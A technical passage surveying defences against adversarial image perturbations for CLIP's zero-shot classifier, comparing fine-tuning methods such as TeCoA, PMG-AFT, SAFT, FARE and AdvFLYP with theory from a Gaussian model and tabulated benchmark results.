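A classifier built from one example has an error below 0.1% on clean images but misclassifies about half the attacked ones. Its weights are mostly noise from that one example. This noise largely cancels out on clean images, but an attacker can exploit every weight, however noisy. Averaging more examples reduces the noise that the attacker can exploit.

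While noise dominates $w$, the lead is about $\sqrt{nd}/\sigma^2$ times its spread, and the attacker can reduce it by about $\epsilon\sqrt d/\sigma$ times that spread. The lead exceeds this reduction once $n$ is greater than about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$, the number of examples needed grows as $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant multiple of this number is enough to bring the robust error down to 1%, whereas a single example is enough for 1% error on clean images, whatever $d$ is.

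They also prove that no other learning method can do much better. Given $n$ examples, let $z$ be the learner's best estimate of the centre of class +1, so that $-z$ is the estimate for class −1. If every entry of $z$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract $z$ from images of class +1 and add it to images of class −1. To the learner, both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than chance. The attack remains possible until $n$ reaches the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. It uses one fixed perturbation per class and requires no access to the classifier.

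With the 150,528 colour values of a CLIP input and ε = 0.25, $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ is about 24. This isn't an estimate for CLIP, because ε in this model is relative to the distance between the classes and photographs aren't Gaussian clouds. The result also depends heavily on how the data are distributed. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every entry is 1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each entry back to 1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too. A similar rounding step helped on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

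### When unlabelled images close the gap

Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. independently showed that the extra examples in the Gaussian model don't need correct labels. They used self-training, in which the learner trains an ordinary classifier on a few labelled examples, uses it to estimate labels (pseudo-labels) for many unlabelled ones, and averages the pseudo-labelled examples as before.

If a share $p$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the average contains $(1-2p)\mu$ instead of $\mu$, while the noise stays about the same. To make up for the weaker signal, the learner needs roughly $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many examples, or about nine times as many when a third of the labels are wrong. With half of them wrong, no number of examples is enough, and with more than half wrong, the average points towards the wrong class.

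Carmon and colleagues choose the noise level so that an ordinary classifier trained on $n_0$ labelled examples has an error of at most a third. They prove that adding a number of unlabelled examples proportional to $n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ reduces the robust error to 0.1%. The constant of proportionality in their proof is 288, compared with 4 when all the examples have labels. Uesato and colleagues assume less noise and need only one labelled example. In both cases, the learner needs many examples to become robust, but only enough labels to be fairly accurate on clean ones.

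In experiments with neural networks, adding unlabelled images improved robust accuracy almost as much as adding labelled ones. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Carmon and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 75.3% at 4/255 with 73,000 labelled images. It rose to 86.0% when they added 531,000 images with pseudo-labels, and to 86.4% when the added images had their true labels. On CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues started with 4,000 labelled images and a robust accuracy of 32.5% at 8/255. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, and true labels for those images would have given 55.5%.

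The unlabelled images have to resemble the task's images. In the Gaussian model, if only half of the unlabelled examples are relevant, the learner needs four times as many in total. When Uesato and colleagues drew their 32,000 unlabelled images from a web collection instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 48.6%. In a larger experiment with all the CIFAR-10 labels, 500,000 web images gave a worse result than 200,000. They attribute this to the larger set containing more unrelated images.

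These experiments also used labels in less obvious ways. Both teams selected their web images with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labels, and Uesato and colleagues set aside 10,000 training images, presumably labelled, for validation. A defender with no labels would need other ways to select images and validate.

### What carries over to a zero-shot defender

A zero-shot defender has one advantage over the learners in these studies, because CLIP can supply pseudo-labels without any labelled examples. CLIP's average clean error is 38%, which self-training can tolerate. Uesato and colleagues tried pseudo-labels with error rates from 7% to 48% on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy hardly changed at error rates up to 23%, and even at 48% it was 6.3 points higher than without the unlabelled images. However, those runs also included 4,000 correctly labelled images, which may have reduced the harm from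 wrong pseudo-labels.

CLIP's errors on EuroSAT and FGVC Aircraft are outside that range, and they are also systematic. In *Handling Imbalanced Pseudolabels for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) examined CLIP on RESISC45, a set of aerial and satellite images in 45 classes. For about 5% of the classes, the name's text embedding was far from the images it should describe. CLIP confused about 30% of the classes with similar ones. If CLIP labels most images of one class as another, adding more images only reinforces the mistake.

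Discarding uncertain pseudo-labels doesn't reliably fix this, because many of the errors on confused classes are confident. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) found strongly biased predictions on EuroSAT and several other datasets, and reports that a stricter confidence threshold can make the imbalance between classes worse.

A defender can correct some of these errors using unlabelled task images. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that images from the five worst RESISC45 classes mostly formed clusters, so the image encoder could tell them apart even though the class names didn't fit. Their method finds such clusters and matches them to better descriptions written by a language model. *Enhancing CLIP with CLIP* (2023) reports that repeatedly refining pseudo-labels while tuning prompts raised clean accuracy by 15.2 points without any labels.

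Many zero-shot defenders have no pool of unlabelled task images. A service that receives one image at a time can't look for clusters, and Cygert and colleagues used batches of ten because some adaptation methods work poorly on single images. If the class list arrives only with the request, the defender has no time to collect images and retrain. If the defender stores incoming images for later training, some may already have been attacked, and CLIP would mislabel nearly all of those. The pool therefore has to come from a source the attacker can't reach.

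The defender can train the encoder to keep its embeddings stable without a class list, and can do so in advance on images from other sources. The Gaussian results give some reason to expect this to work, but they don't guarantee that stability learned on web photographs extends to satellite images.

### What labels would not solve

Some of the defender's problems would remain even if every image had a correct label. In the SVHN experiment with 604,000 labelled images, accuracy was 97.5% on clean images and 86.4% under attack. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues used all 50,000 labels and 500,000 additional images, and their network's accuracy still fell from 89.7% on clean images to 62.5% under attack at 8/255. Ordinary training on the same data gave 96.4% clean accuracy, so training for robustness lowered clean accuracy by an amount that missing labels can't explain.

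That ordinarily trained network had a robust accuracy of 0%, whereas in the Gaussian model enough data makes even a simple average robust. For neural networks, robustness depends on the training objective as well as the amount of data, which is consistent with CLIP's vulnerability despite its huge training set.

Carmon and colleagues also point to theoretical work on other obstacles. In some settings, the data suffice to identify a robust classifier, but finding it may take too much computation. In others, robust and ordinary accuracy conflict. Schmidt and colleagues discuss a proof that every classifier's robustness is limited, even with unlimited data. They doubt that these limits explain why current models fail, because the same limits would apply to human vision, and people easily recognise most images that fool a network.

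Even with labels, the defender could only approximate the inner maximisation of adversarial training, so a model could learn to resist the attack used in training and still fail against a better one. The defender would also still have to guess the attacker's budget, and an attacker with the model could still search it for weaknesses after the defender had stopped adjusting it.

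## Can labelled data from another task make the encoder robust?

A defender with no labels for their own task can still use labels from another task. ImageNet alone has enough labelled photographs for standard adversarial training. The resulting encoder helps the defender only if its robustness extends to classes outside the training set.

Ordinary adversarial training is unlikely to produce such an encoder. It usually adds an output layer with one unit per training class, so nothing keeps the image embeddings close to the text embeddings used for zero-shot classification. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks this link between images and text.

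### Training attacked images to match their class names

Mao, Geng and colleagues found a way to keep the link, which they describe in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), uses the text embeddings of the class names as the output layer and never changes them. For a batch of $N$ labelled images, the loss is

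$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\cdot g(t_{y_i})/\gamma\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\cdot g(t_k)/\gamma\big)}$$

This is the cross-entropy of the zero-shot classifier on attacked images. PGD computes the perturbations $\delta_i$, and training updates only the image encoder's weights θ.

In the earlier example, the attacked cat picture had probabilities of 26.8% for "cat" and 72.7% for "dog". At a temperature of 0.01, the training step pulls its embedding towards "cat" with a weight of 73.2 and pushes it away from "dog" with a weight of 72.7. On the clean picture, the pull towards "cat" would have been only 5.0. Training doesn't change CLIP's text encoder, so the user can still type in any class names.

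Mao and colleagues trained the encoder on ImageNet for ten epochs (passes through the data), using two-step PGD at 1/255. Across ImageNet and 15 datasets that the encoder had not trained on, robust accuracy averaged more than 31 points higher than undefended CLIP's. They call their training set small, while *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) counts the need for data on ImageNet's scale as a drawback. ImageNet is about 0.3% of the size of CLIP's training set, but few defenders could label that many images themselves.

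According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), TeCoA works better with ten PGD steps, two epochs and a different optimiser than with its original training recipe. *Robust CLIP* reports that a TeCoA encoder retrained in a similar way clearly beat the published one on ImageNet and on other datasets. Results reported for TeCoA therefore depend on who trained the encoder and how.

### Using the original CLIP as a guide

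Fine-tuning on one dataset can overwrite much of what CLIP learned from the web. To limit this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, added two terms to TeCoA's loss. Their method, PMG-AFT, minimises

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{orig}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{clean}})$$

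where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. $P_{\text{adv}}$ is the list of class probabilities that the fine-tuned encoder gives for an attacked image, $P_{\text{orig}}$ is the original CLIP's list for the same attacked image, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ is the fine-tuned encoder's list for the clean image. Wang and colleagues set α and β to 1.

The term with $P_{\text{orig}}$ keeps information that a label lacks, because CLIP's probabilities also show which wrong classes are plausible, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. But the original encoder is a weak guide at first because it is given the attacked image. When training starts, it is identical to the encoder being trained, so the attack fools both and the term is zero. The guide becomes useful only as the two encoders diverge and attacks on one work less well on the other.

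Wang and colleagues trained PMG-AFT on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. They tested it on TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets with ten-step PGD at 1/255. Average robust accuracy was 31.95%, compared with 26.96% for TeCoA, and clean accuracy was 55.71%, compared with 46.99%. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell to 17.91% for PMG-AFT and 10.33% for TeCoA. Their PGD attack was probably weak, since undefended CLIP kept 17.38% robust accuracy under it, far above the 2.70% that Xing and colleagues measured.

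Adding the guide alone raised clean accuracy by 11.3 points over TeCoA, but robust accuracy by only 1.5. Adding the term that compares attacked and clean images then raised robust accuracy by another 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. So the original CLIP mainly preserved clean accuracy, and most of the extra robustness came from the comparison term, which doesn't use the original CLIP.

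### The same methods in one comparison

Xing and colleagues trained both methods themselves on TinyImageNet and tested them on 16 other datasets. They attacked each encoder with ten steps of PGD, computed using that encoder's own weights. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 1/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.51 | 2.70 | 0.09 |
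| Fine-tuned on clean images | 55.80 | 2.91 | 0.96 |
| TeCoA, trained at 1/255 | 40.25 | 26.54 | 6.51 |
| PMG-AFT, trained at 1/255 | 42.30 | 28.76 | 7.03 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 35.57 | not reported | 10.03 |
| PMG-AFT, trained at 4/255 | 37.58 | not reported | 10.70 |

Robustness transfers across tasks. Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images raised its robust accuracy about tenfold on datasets not used in training, while fine-tuning on clean images left it almost as vulnerable as before. The source of the errors also changed. An attack at 1/255 adds only 14 points of error for TeCoA, compared with 59 for the original CLIP, but the clean error has grown from 38 points to 60. At this budget, making TeCoA's predictions fully stable under attack would reduce its error less than restoring its lost clean accuracy.

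The averages slightly overstate TeCoA's robustness. On the two-class tumour dataset, TeCoA had 49.96% accuracy on clean images and 48.24% under attack, which is roughly what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. Without this dataset, TeCoA's average accuracy under attack at 1/255 falls from 26.5% to 25.1%. For the encoder trained and attacked at 4/255, the average falls from 10.0% to 7.8%. That encoder had 0.41% accuracy under attack on cars and 0.12% on aircraft.

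PMG-AFT's advantage over TeCoA was also smaller here than in Wang and colleagues' own experiments. Zhang and colleagues also ran both methods, with 100 steps of PGD. All three studies used CLIP ViT-B/32, TinyImageNet and a budget of 1/255, but their test datasets differ slightly.

| Study | TeCoA, clean | PMG-AFT, clean | TeCoA, attacked | PMG-AFT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 46.99 | 55.71 | 26.96 | 31.95 |
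| Xing and colleagues | 40.25 | 42.30 | 26.54 | 28.76 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 43.08 | 37.42 | 26.00 | 27.54 |

PMG-AFT was more robust in all three studies, by 1.5 to 5 points. Its clean accuracy was 8.7 points higher in one study, 2.1 higher in another and lower in the third, so this benefit is hard to rely on. Different settings may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues compared values of α and β by average accuracy on the test datasets, whereas Xing and colleagues used only a held-out tenth of TinyImageNet. A defender without labelled task data can only use Xing and colleagues' approach.

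### Attacking richer descriptions

TeCoA and PMG-AFT compute their training attacks against a single prompt per class. Zhang and colleagues found that such attacks often fail to lower an image's similarity to longer descriptions of the same class, and they suspected that weak training attacks produce a less robust encoder. Their method, SAFT (semantic-aware adversarial fine-tuning), uses a language model to describe what each class looks like and keeps the five descriptions whose embeddings are closest to that of the class name, which removes invented or irrelevant ones. The attack lowers the image's average similarity to these descriptions, and training raises it again.

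With $M$ descriptions per class, that average can be rewritten:

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(x+\delta)\cdot g(t_y^{(m)})=f(x+\delta)\cdot\bar g_y,\qquad \bar g_y=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} g(t_y^{(m)})$$

The attacker therefore only has to push the image away from one averaged vector, rather than defeat each description separately. Any benefit must come from $\bar g_y$ representing the class better than a standard prompt does.

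Zhang and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet for ten epochs with two-step PGD at 1/255 and tested with the same perturbation limit on 15 other datasets. They built SAFT on the loss of TGA-ZSR, a 2024 method that adds text-guided attention to adversarial fine-tuning, so TGA-ZSR is the fairest baseline for judging the effect of the descriptions.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
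| TeCoA | 43.08 | 26.00 | 23.64 |
| PMG-AFT | 37.42 | 27.54 | 26.69 |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.58 | 31.50 | 28.89 |
| SAFT | 55.27 | 35.35 | 30.06 |

The descriptions added 3.85 points under PGD, of which 1.71 came from filtering them, but only 1.17 points under AutoAttack. SAFT's average under PGD had a standard deviation of 1.04 between runs, so the AutoAttack gain could be partly chance. Another reason for caution is that Zhang and colleagues chose the number of descriptions using results on TinyImageNet and three of the test datasets.

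It is also unclear whether SAFT works by making the encoder less dependent on wording. If it did, its lead over TGA-ZSR should grow when the user's prompt differs from the standard one. On three datasets, the lead was 6.41 points with the standard prompt and at most 6.96 with any of 12 others. Better class descriptions seem to help about equally whichever prompt the user types.

### Why robustness transfers

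Papers proposing these methods usually credit the text encoder. Related classes have related text embeddings, so an image encoder that learns to keep attacked images of dogs near "dog" might also keep attacked images of wolves near "wolf". *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* relies on this consistency to extend robustness to new categories. Using the text embeddings directly gave poor results because the embeddings of different classes were too similar, so the method first spreads them apart.

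Mao and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better than a learned visual prompt when training used class texts, and worse when it didn't. So the text matters, but transfer doesn't require it. FARE, which trains without labels or class texts, still reached 20.00% robust accuracy in Xing and colleagues' comparison.

A simpler possibility is that training on attacked images makes the encoder less sensitive to small image changes in general. The distance an image embedding moves limits how much an attack can change the gap between any two classes' scores. An encoder whose embeddings move less should therefore be harder to attack, whatever the class list.

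Xing and colleagues measured the movement by adding random noise $n$ to clean images and computing

$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|_2}{\|f(x)\|_2}$$

Adversarial fine-tuning reduced τ by orders of magnitude. FARE reduced it less than TeCoA and PMG-AFT did and was also less robust. This pattern fits Xing and colleagues' view that reduced sensitivity is the key mechanism, but they didn't vary sensitivity separately from the training method. A small τ can also mislead, because an encoder that gave every image nearly the same embedding would have a τ close to zero and be useless. Comparing how far an image's embedding moves with the typical distance between embeddings of different images would distinguish a stable encoder from one that maps all images to nearly the same point.

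The third candidate is overlap between the training classes and the test classes. TinyImageNet consists of common animals and objects, and so do several of the test datasets. In Xing and colleagues' results at 1/255, robust accuracy was indeed highest on everyday objects:

| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | Fine-tuned on clean images, clean | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
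| STL10 | 96.4 | 94.5 | 87.4 | 70.1 |
| Caltech101 | 85.7 | 83.6 | 71.7 | 55.5 |
| Pets | 87.4 | 84.1 | 62.1 | 38.4 |
| Flowers102 | 65.5 | 53.4 | 36.8 | 21.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 52.0 | 42.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 |
| Food101 | 83.9 | 64.9 | 30.0 | 13.9 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 20.1 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 2.5 |

These numbers are not enough to answer the question, because the datasets least like TinyImageNet are often those whose classes are most similar to one another. A proper test would be to remove every training class that resembles a test class, retrain, and measure how much robustness is lost, which none of these studies does.

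The closest test is in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which evaluated PMG-AFT, trained on ImageNet, on four datasets that share ImageNet's classes but differ in style or difficulty. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, robust accuracy was 39.42% on ImageNet and averaged 19.66% on the other four. Across those four, it ranged from 40.95% on artistic renditions to 3.01% on photographs selected for being hard to classify. Sharing classes therefore does not guarantee robustness, although hard photographs would lower any classifier's score.

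Comparing PMG-AFT with AdvFLYP, which trains on web images and captions instead, is more informative. PMG-AFT was 8.3 points more robust than AdvFLYP on ImageNet, but 1 point less robust on average across the other four datasets. If knowing the class list in advance were a large advantage, PMG-AFT should have led on those datasets too. Its lead on ImageNet probably came from ImageNet's particular images.

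### Why clean accuracy falls

TeCoA lowered average clean accuracy by 21.3 points in Xing and colleagues' experiments. One cause is overfitting to the surrogate data, TinyImageNet, where accuracy rose from 57.6% to 70.9% while falling elsewhere. As a control, fine-tuning on clean images lowered accuracy on the other datasets by 5.7 points. Overfitting may therefore explain about a quarter of TeCoA's loss, but the other 15.6 points appeared only when the training images were attacked.

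Training on attacked images may make the overfitting worse. Wang and colleagues found that the weights moved further from their original values in adversarial fine-tuning than in ordinary fine-tuning. The guide in PMG-AFT tests this explanation directly because it is meant to keep the encoder's predictions close to those of the original encoder. The guide helped a lot in Wang and colleagues' ablation, which supports the explanation, but the much weaker results in the other two studies don't support it.

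TinyImageNet also seems a poor choice of surrogate. Its images are 64×64 pixels, which the defender enlarges to CLIP's 224×224, so they contain little fine detail for the encoder to learn from. Even ordinary fine-tuning on them lowered accuracy by 19 points on food and 10 on cars, but only 2 on STL10.

Zhang and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with one epoch on ImageNet, which involves about as many training images as ten epochs on TinyImageNet. PMG-AFT's average clean accuracy rose from 37.4% to 55.0%, and that of a SAFT variant rose from 56.0% to 63.7%. Swapping the training set changes the test datasets slightly, which could account for a point or two of the increase. ImageNet has more classes and sharper, more varied images, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences helped. *AGFT* (2026) warns that PMG-AFT's default settings, developed on a smaller dataset,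 may not suit ImageNet.

Better surrogate data is unlikely to prevent all of the loss of clean accuracy. Even on TinyImageNet, where a shift between training and test data can't be the cause, TeCoA was 6.2 points less accurate on clean images than the encoder fine-tuned without attacks. When Xing and colleagues raised the attack budget used in training to 4/255, with the same images and labels, TeCoA's clean accuracy fell by another 7.0 points on TinyImageNet and 4.7 on the other datasets.

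Reduced sensitivity is a plausible reason for the remaining loss of clean accuracy. An encoder that ignores faint texture gives an attacker less to exploit, but it may also miss the details that distinguish two car models or two dishes. TeCoA kept 91% of CLIP's clean accuracy on STL10, 40% on cars and 36% on food, as this explanation would predict. This is only a correlation, since none of these studies directly tested whether the encoder needed the visual details it had stopped responding to in order to classify the images it now gets wrong.

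### Robust prompts also use surrogate labels

A defender can leave both encoders unchanged and train only a prompt. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes text and visual versions of this method, called adversarial prompt tuning. A text prompt replaces words such as "a photo of a" with learned vectors, and a visual prompt adds a learned pattern to every image.

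Training a prompt adversarially on ImageNet still requires ImageNet's labels to identify the class each attacked image should match. The defender then reuses the learned prompt on the new task with new class names, as with TeCoA's weights. A defence that starts from such prompts, as TAPT does, therefore uses surrogate labels even if it uses none at test time.

Training fewer parameters lowered both robust and clean accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests. A visual prompt trained on TinyImageNet with TeCoA's loss gave 18.27% robust accuracy under their PGD attack and 28.50% clean accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole image encoder gave 26.96% and 46.99%. The prompt's robust accuracy was less than one percentage point above that of undefended CLIP.

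## Can the encoder be made robust without class labels?

Unlike TeCoA and PMG-AFT, which need a class label for every training image, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) needs only the images. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues introduced it in *Robust CLIP*. FARE trains the encoder to give an attacked image the embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean one. The training uses no class names, captions or text encoder.

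### Holding the embedding in place

Let $\phi_0$ be the original image encoder and $\phi_\theta$ the copy that the defender trains, both without the usual scaling of embeddings to length 1. The loss for an image $x$ is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi_\theta(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The copy starts out identical to the original encoder. At each training step, the defender runs PGD on the copy to find the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest from $\phi_0(x)$, then adjusts θ to move that embedding back toward $\phi_0(x)$. The original encoder never changes, so the target stays fixed.

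The same loss also protects clean accuracy. The permitted perturbations include δ = 0, so the maximum error is at least as large as the error on the clean image, and reducing the maximum limits both. Unlike PMG-AFT, FARE gives the original CLIP only clean images, so the attack can't alter the outputs used as training targets.

An encoder that holds its embeddings in place also holds its similarities to every possible prompt. Write $u=\phi_0(x)$ for the original embedding, $v=\phi_\theta(x+\delta)$ for the new encoder's embedding of the attacked image, and $g$ for the text embedding of any prompt, scaled to length 1. The dot product of a vector with $g$ can't exceed that vector's length, so the similarity changes by at most

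$$\left|g\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}-g\cdot\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right|\le\left\|\frac{v}{\|v\|}-\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right\|$$

Subtracting and adding $v/\|u\|$ on the right splits the difference into two parts:

$$\left\|\frac{v}{\|v\|}-\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right\|\le\left\|\frac{v}{\|v\|}-\frac{v}{\|u\|}\right\|+\frac{\|v-u\|}{\|u\|}=\frac{\big|\|u\|-\|v\|\big|}{\|u\|}+\frac{\|v-u\|}{\|u\|}\le\frac{2\|v-u\|}{\|u\|}$$

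The last step holds because the lengths of two vectors can't differ by more than the distance between the vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues state this result for a clean image that both encoders receive, but their proof works for any two vectors, so the result also holds for attacked images.

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the limit is the same for any class names, wording or number of classes, including classes that nobody considered during training.

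If the error is 1% of the embedding's length, the embedding's similarity to any prompt can change by at most 0.02. In the earlier example, "cat" led "dog" by 0.03. That lead is safe if each similarity changes by less than 0.015, which requires an error below 0.75%. This limit is stricter than necessary, because similar prompts tend to gain and lose similarity together. For two prompts whose embeddings are 0.63 apart, the gap between their similarities can change by at most 0.63 times the limit for a single prompt, so a lead of 0.03 would be safe with an error of up to about 2.4%.

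None of this guarantees that a FARE encoder is robust, because the embedding error may be larger on new images or under a better attack than it was in training.

### Results on the larger encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-L/14 for two epochs on ImageNet's images, with ten PGD steps at 2/255 or 4/255. This took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP itself. They trained TeCoA encoders in the same way but with labels, and tested all the encoders with two 100-step APGD attacks from AutoAttack. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

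| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE kept about 7 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at both training budgets, with similar robustness in most comparisons. The exception was when encoders trained at 2/255 were attacked at 4/255. TeCoA was 6.5 points ahead there, so a defender who underestimates the attacker's budget loses more robustness with FARE.

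FARE's half-point lead in the last column comes from the two-class tumour dataset, where its 50.2% accuracy under attack is no better than guessing. Without that dataset, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

Labels clearly helped on ImageNet itself. Of the encoders trained at 4/255, TeCoA kept 44.3% accuracy under attacks of that strength and FARE kept 33.3%. TeCoA fits the encoder to ImageNet's 1,000 class names, which helps on those classes but distorts the rest of the embedding space. On cars, clean accuracy fell from 77.9% with the original CLIP to 63.8% with FARE and 37.9% with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

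FARE preserved embeddings much less well on images unlike those in ImageNet. Its clean accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, slightly below TeCoA's 22.5%. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested the same encoders on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected for being hard to classify. Without any attack, the original CLIP had 70.8% accuracy, FARE 23.7% and TeCoA 19.8%. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of vision-language models on naturally difficult images, also found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. An operator who replaces CLIP with FARE may therefore lose more accuracy in everyday use than the average of 13 benchmarks suggests.

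### Why another study found much lower robustness

Xing and colleagues trained FARE themselves and measured 20.00% robust accuracy at 1/255 and 51.02% clean accuracy, averaged over 16 datasets. TeCoA's robust accuracy was 6.5 points higher in the same experiment, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues found the two about equally robust. Two other experiments help explain why these findings differ.

| Study | Encoder | Training images | Training attack | Clean | Attacked |
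|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 10 steps, 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 at 2/255 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 10 steps, 4/255 | 48.6 | 33.7 at 2/255 |
| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 2 steps, 1/255 | 59.5 | 21.9 at 1/255 |
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | 2 steps, 1/255 | 51.0 | 20.0 at 1/255 |

The first two rows differ mainly in encoder size, and the larger encoder adds about 12 points to both clean and robust accuracy. The last two rows differ mainly in the training images. On the 14 test datasets that both studies used, training on ImageNet gave 59.5% clean and 21.9% robust accuracy, while training on TinyImageNet gave 51.1% and 20.7%. TinyImageNet's small, blurry pictures therefore reduced clean accuracy but hardly affected robustness.

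That leaves the training attack. The encoder in the second row is the same size as the one in the third and also learned from ImageNet, yet it withstood attacks twice as large more often. The test datasets differ, but probably not enough to account for a 12-point gap in the harder test. The stronger training attack also reduced clean accuracy more. This encoder lost 15.5 points of CLIP's clean accuracy, while the one trained on the weaker attack lost 2.6.

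Allowing larger perturbations during training is not enough by itself. When Xing and colleagues trained FARE at 4/255, it kept only 3.67% accuracy under attacks of that size, compared with 21.9% for Schlarmann and colleagues' small encoder. If Xing and colleagues kept their two steps of 1/255, the training attack could change a colour value by only half the permitted amount, so FARE would rarely have been trained on the perturbations it was supposed to resist.

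Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, repeated the experiment with ViT-B/32, ImageNet and ten steps at 4/255. On 13 datasets, their FARE encoder had 47.6% clean accuracy and 23.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Their TeCoA encoder had 40.7% and 23.0%. This agrees with Schlarmann and colleagues' results and suggests that FARE can match TeCoA's robustness without labels, provided that the training attack is strong. (Xing and colleagues raised their own FARE encoder from 20.00% to 33.85% with a test-time counterattack, but against an attacker who ignored the counterattack.)

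### Captions in place of class names

FARE discards text altogether. AdvFLYP, the method in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, uses captions from the web and repeats CLIP's original training on attacked images. Each batch contains $N$ pairs of an image $x_i$ and its caption $t_i$. With $s_{ij}=f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\cdot g(t_j)$ for the similarity of attacked image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{AdvFLYP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\gamma)}{\sum_j\exp(s_{ij}/\gamma)}+\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\gamma)}{\sum_j\exp(s_{ji}/\gamma)}\right]$$

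The first term is the loss for matching each image to its caption, and the second is the loss for matching each caption to its image. PGD raises this loss by adjusting all the perturbations in the batch together, because each image is also a candidate match for the other images' captions. Training then lowers the loss by updating the image encoder, with the text encoder fixed.

The experiments used one million random image-caption pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection from the web. The competing methods trained on ImageNet, which is slightly larger. All the encoders were ViT-B/32 models trained against two-step PGD with a budget of 1/255. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 14 datasets under attack at the same budget.

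| Method | Text in training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | none | 59.45 | 21.92 | 20.97 |
| TeCoA | class names | 51.35 | 33.77 | 32.17 |
| PMG-AFT | class names | 54.25 | 35.85 | 33.89 |
| AdvFLYP | captions | 54.27 | 35.99 | 34.94 |
| AdvFLYP with both extra terms | captions | 55.84 | 39.15 | 37.74 |

The fairest comparison is between TeCoA and plain AdvFLYP, as neither has extra loss terms. AdvFLYP, which trains on captions, scored almost 3 points higher than TeCoA, which trains on class names, on both clean images and AutoAttack. The gain is modest, but notable because noisy web captions beat correct labels on a classification test.

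Of the two extra terms in the last row, the first mainly improved robustness and the second mainly improved clean accuracy. The first compares the encoder's match probabilities with those of the original CLIP and with its own on clean images, as PMG-AFT does, but uses the batch's captions instead of class names. Used alone, it raised AdvFLYP's accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4. The second term makes the same two comparisons between embeddings, and it added 3.2 points of clean accuracy and almost no robustness. AdvFLYP with only the first term is directly comparable to PMG-AFT, and it was 3.5 points more robust with nearly the same clean accuracy.

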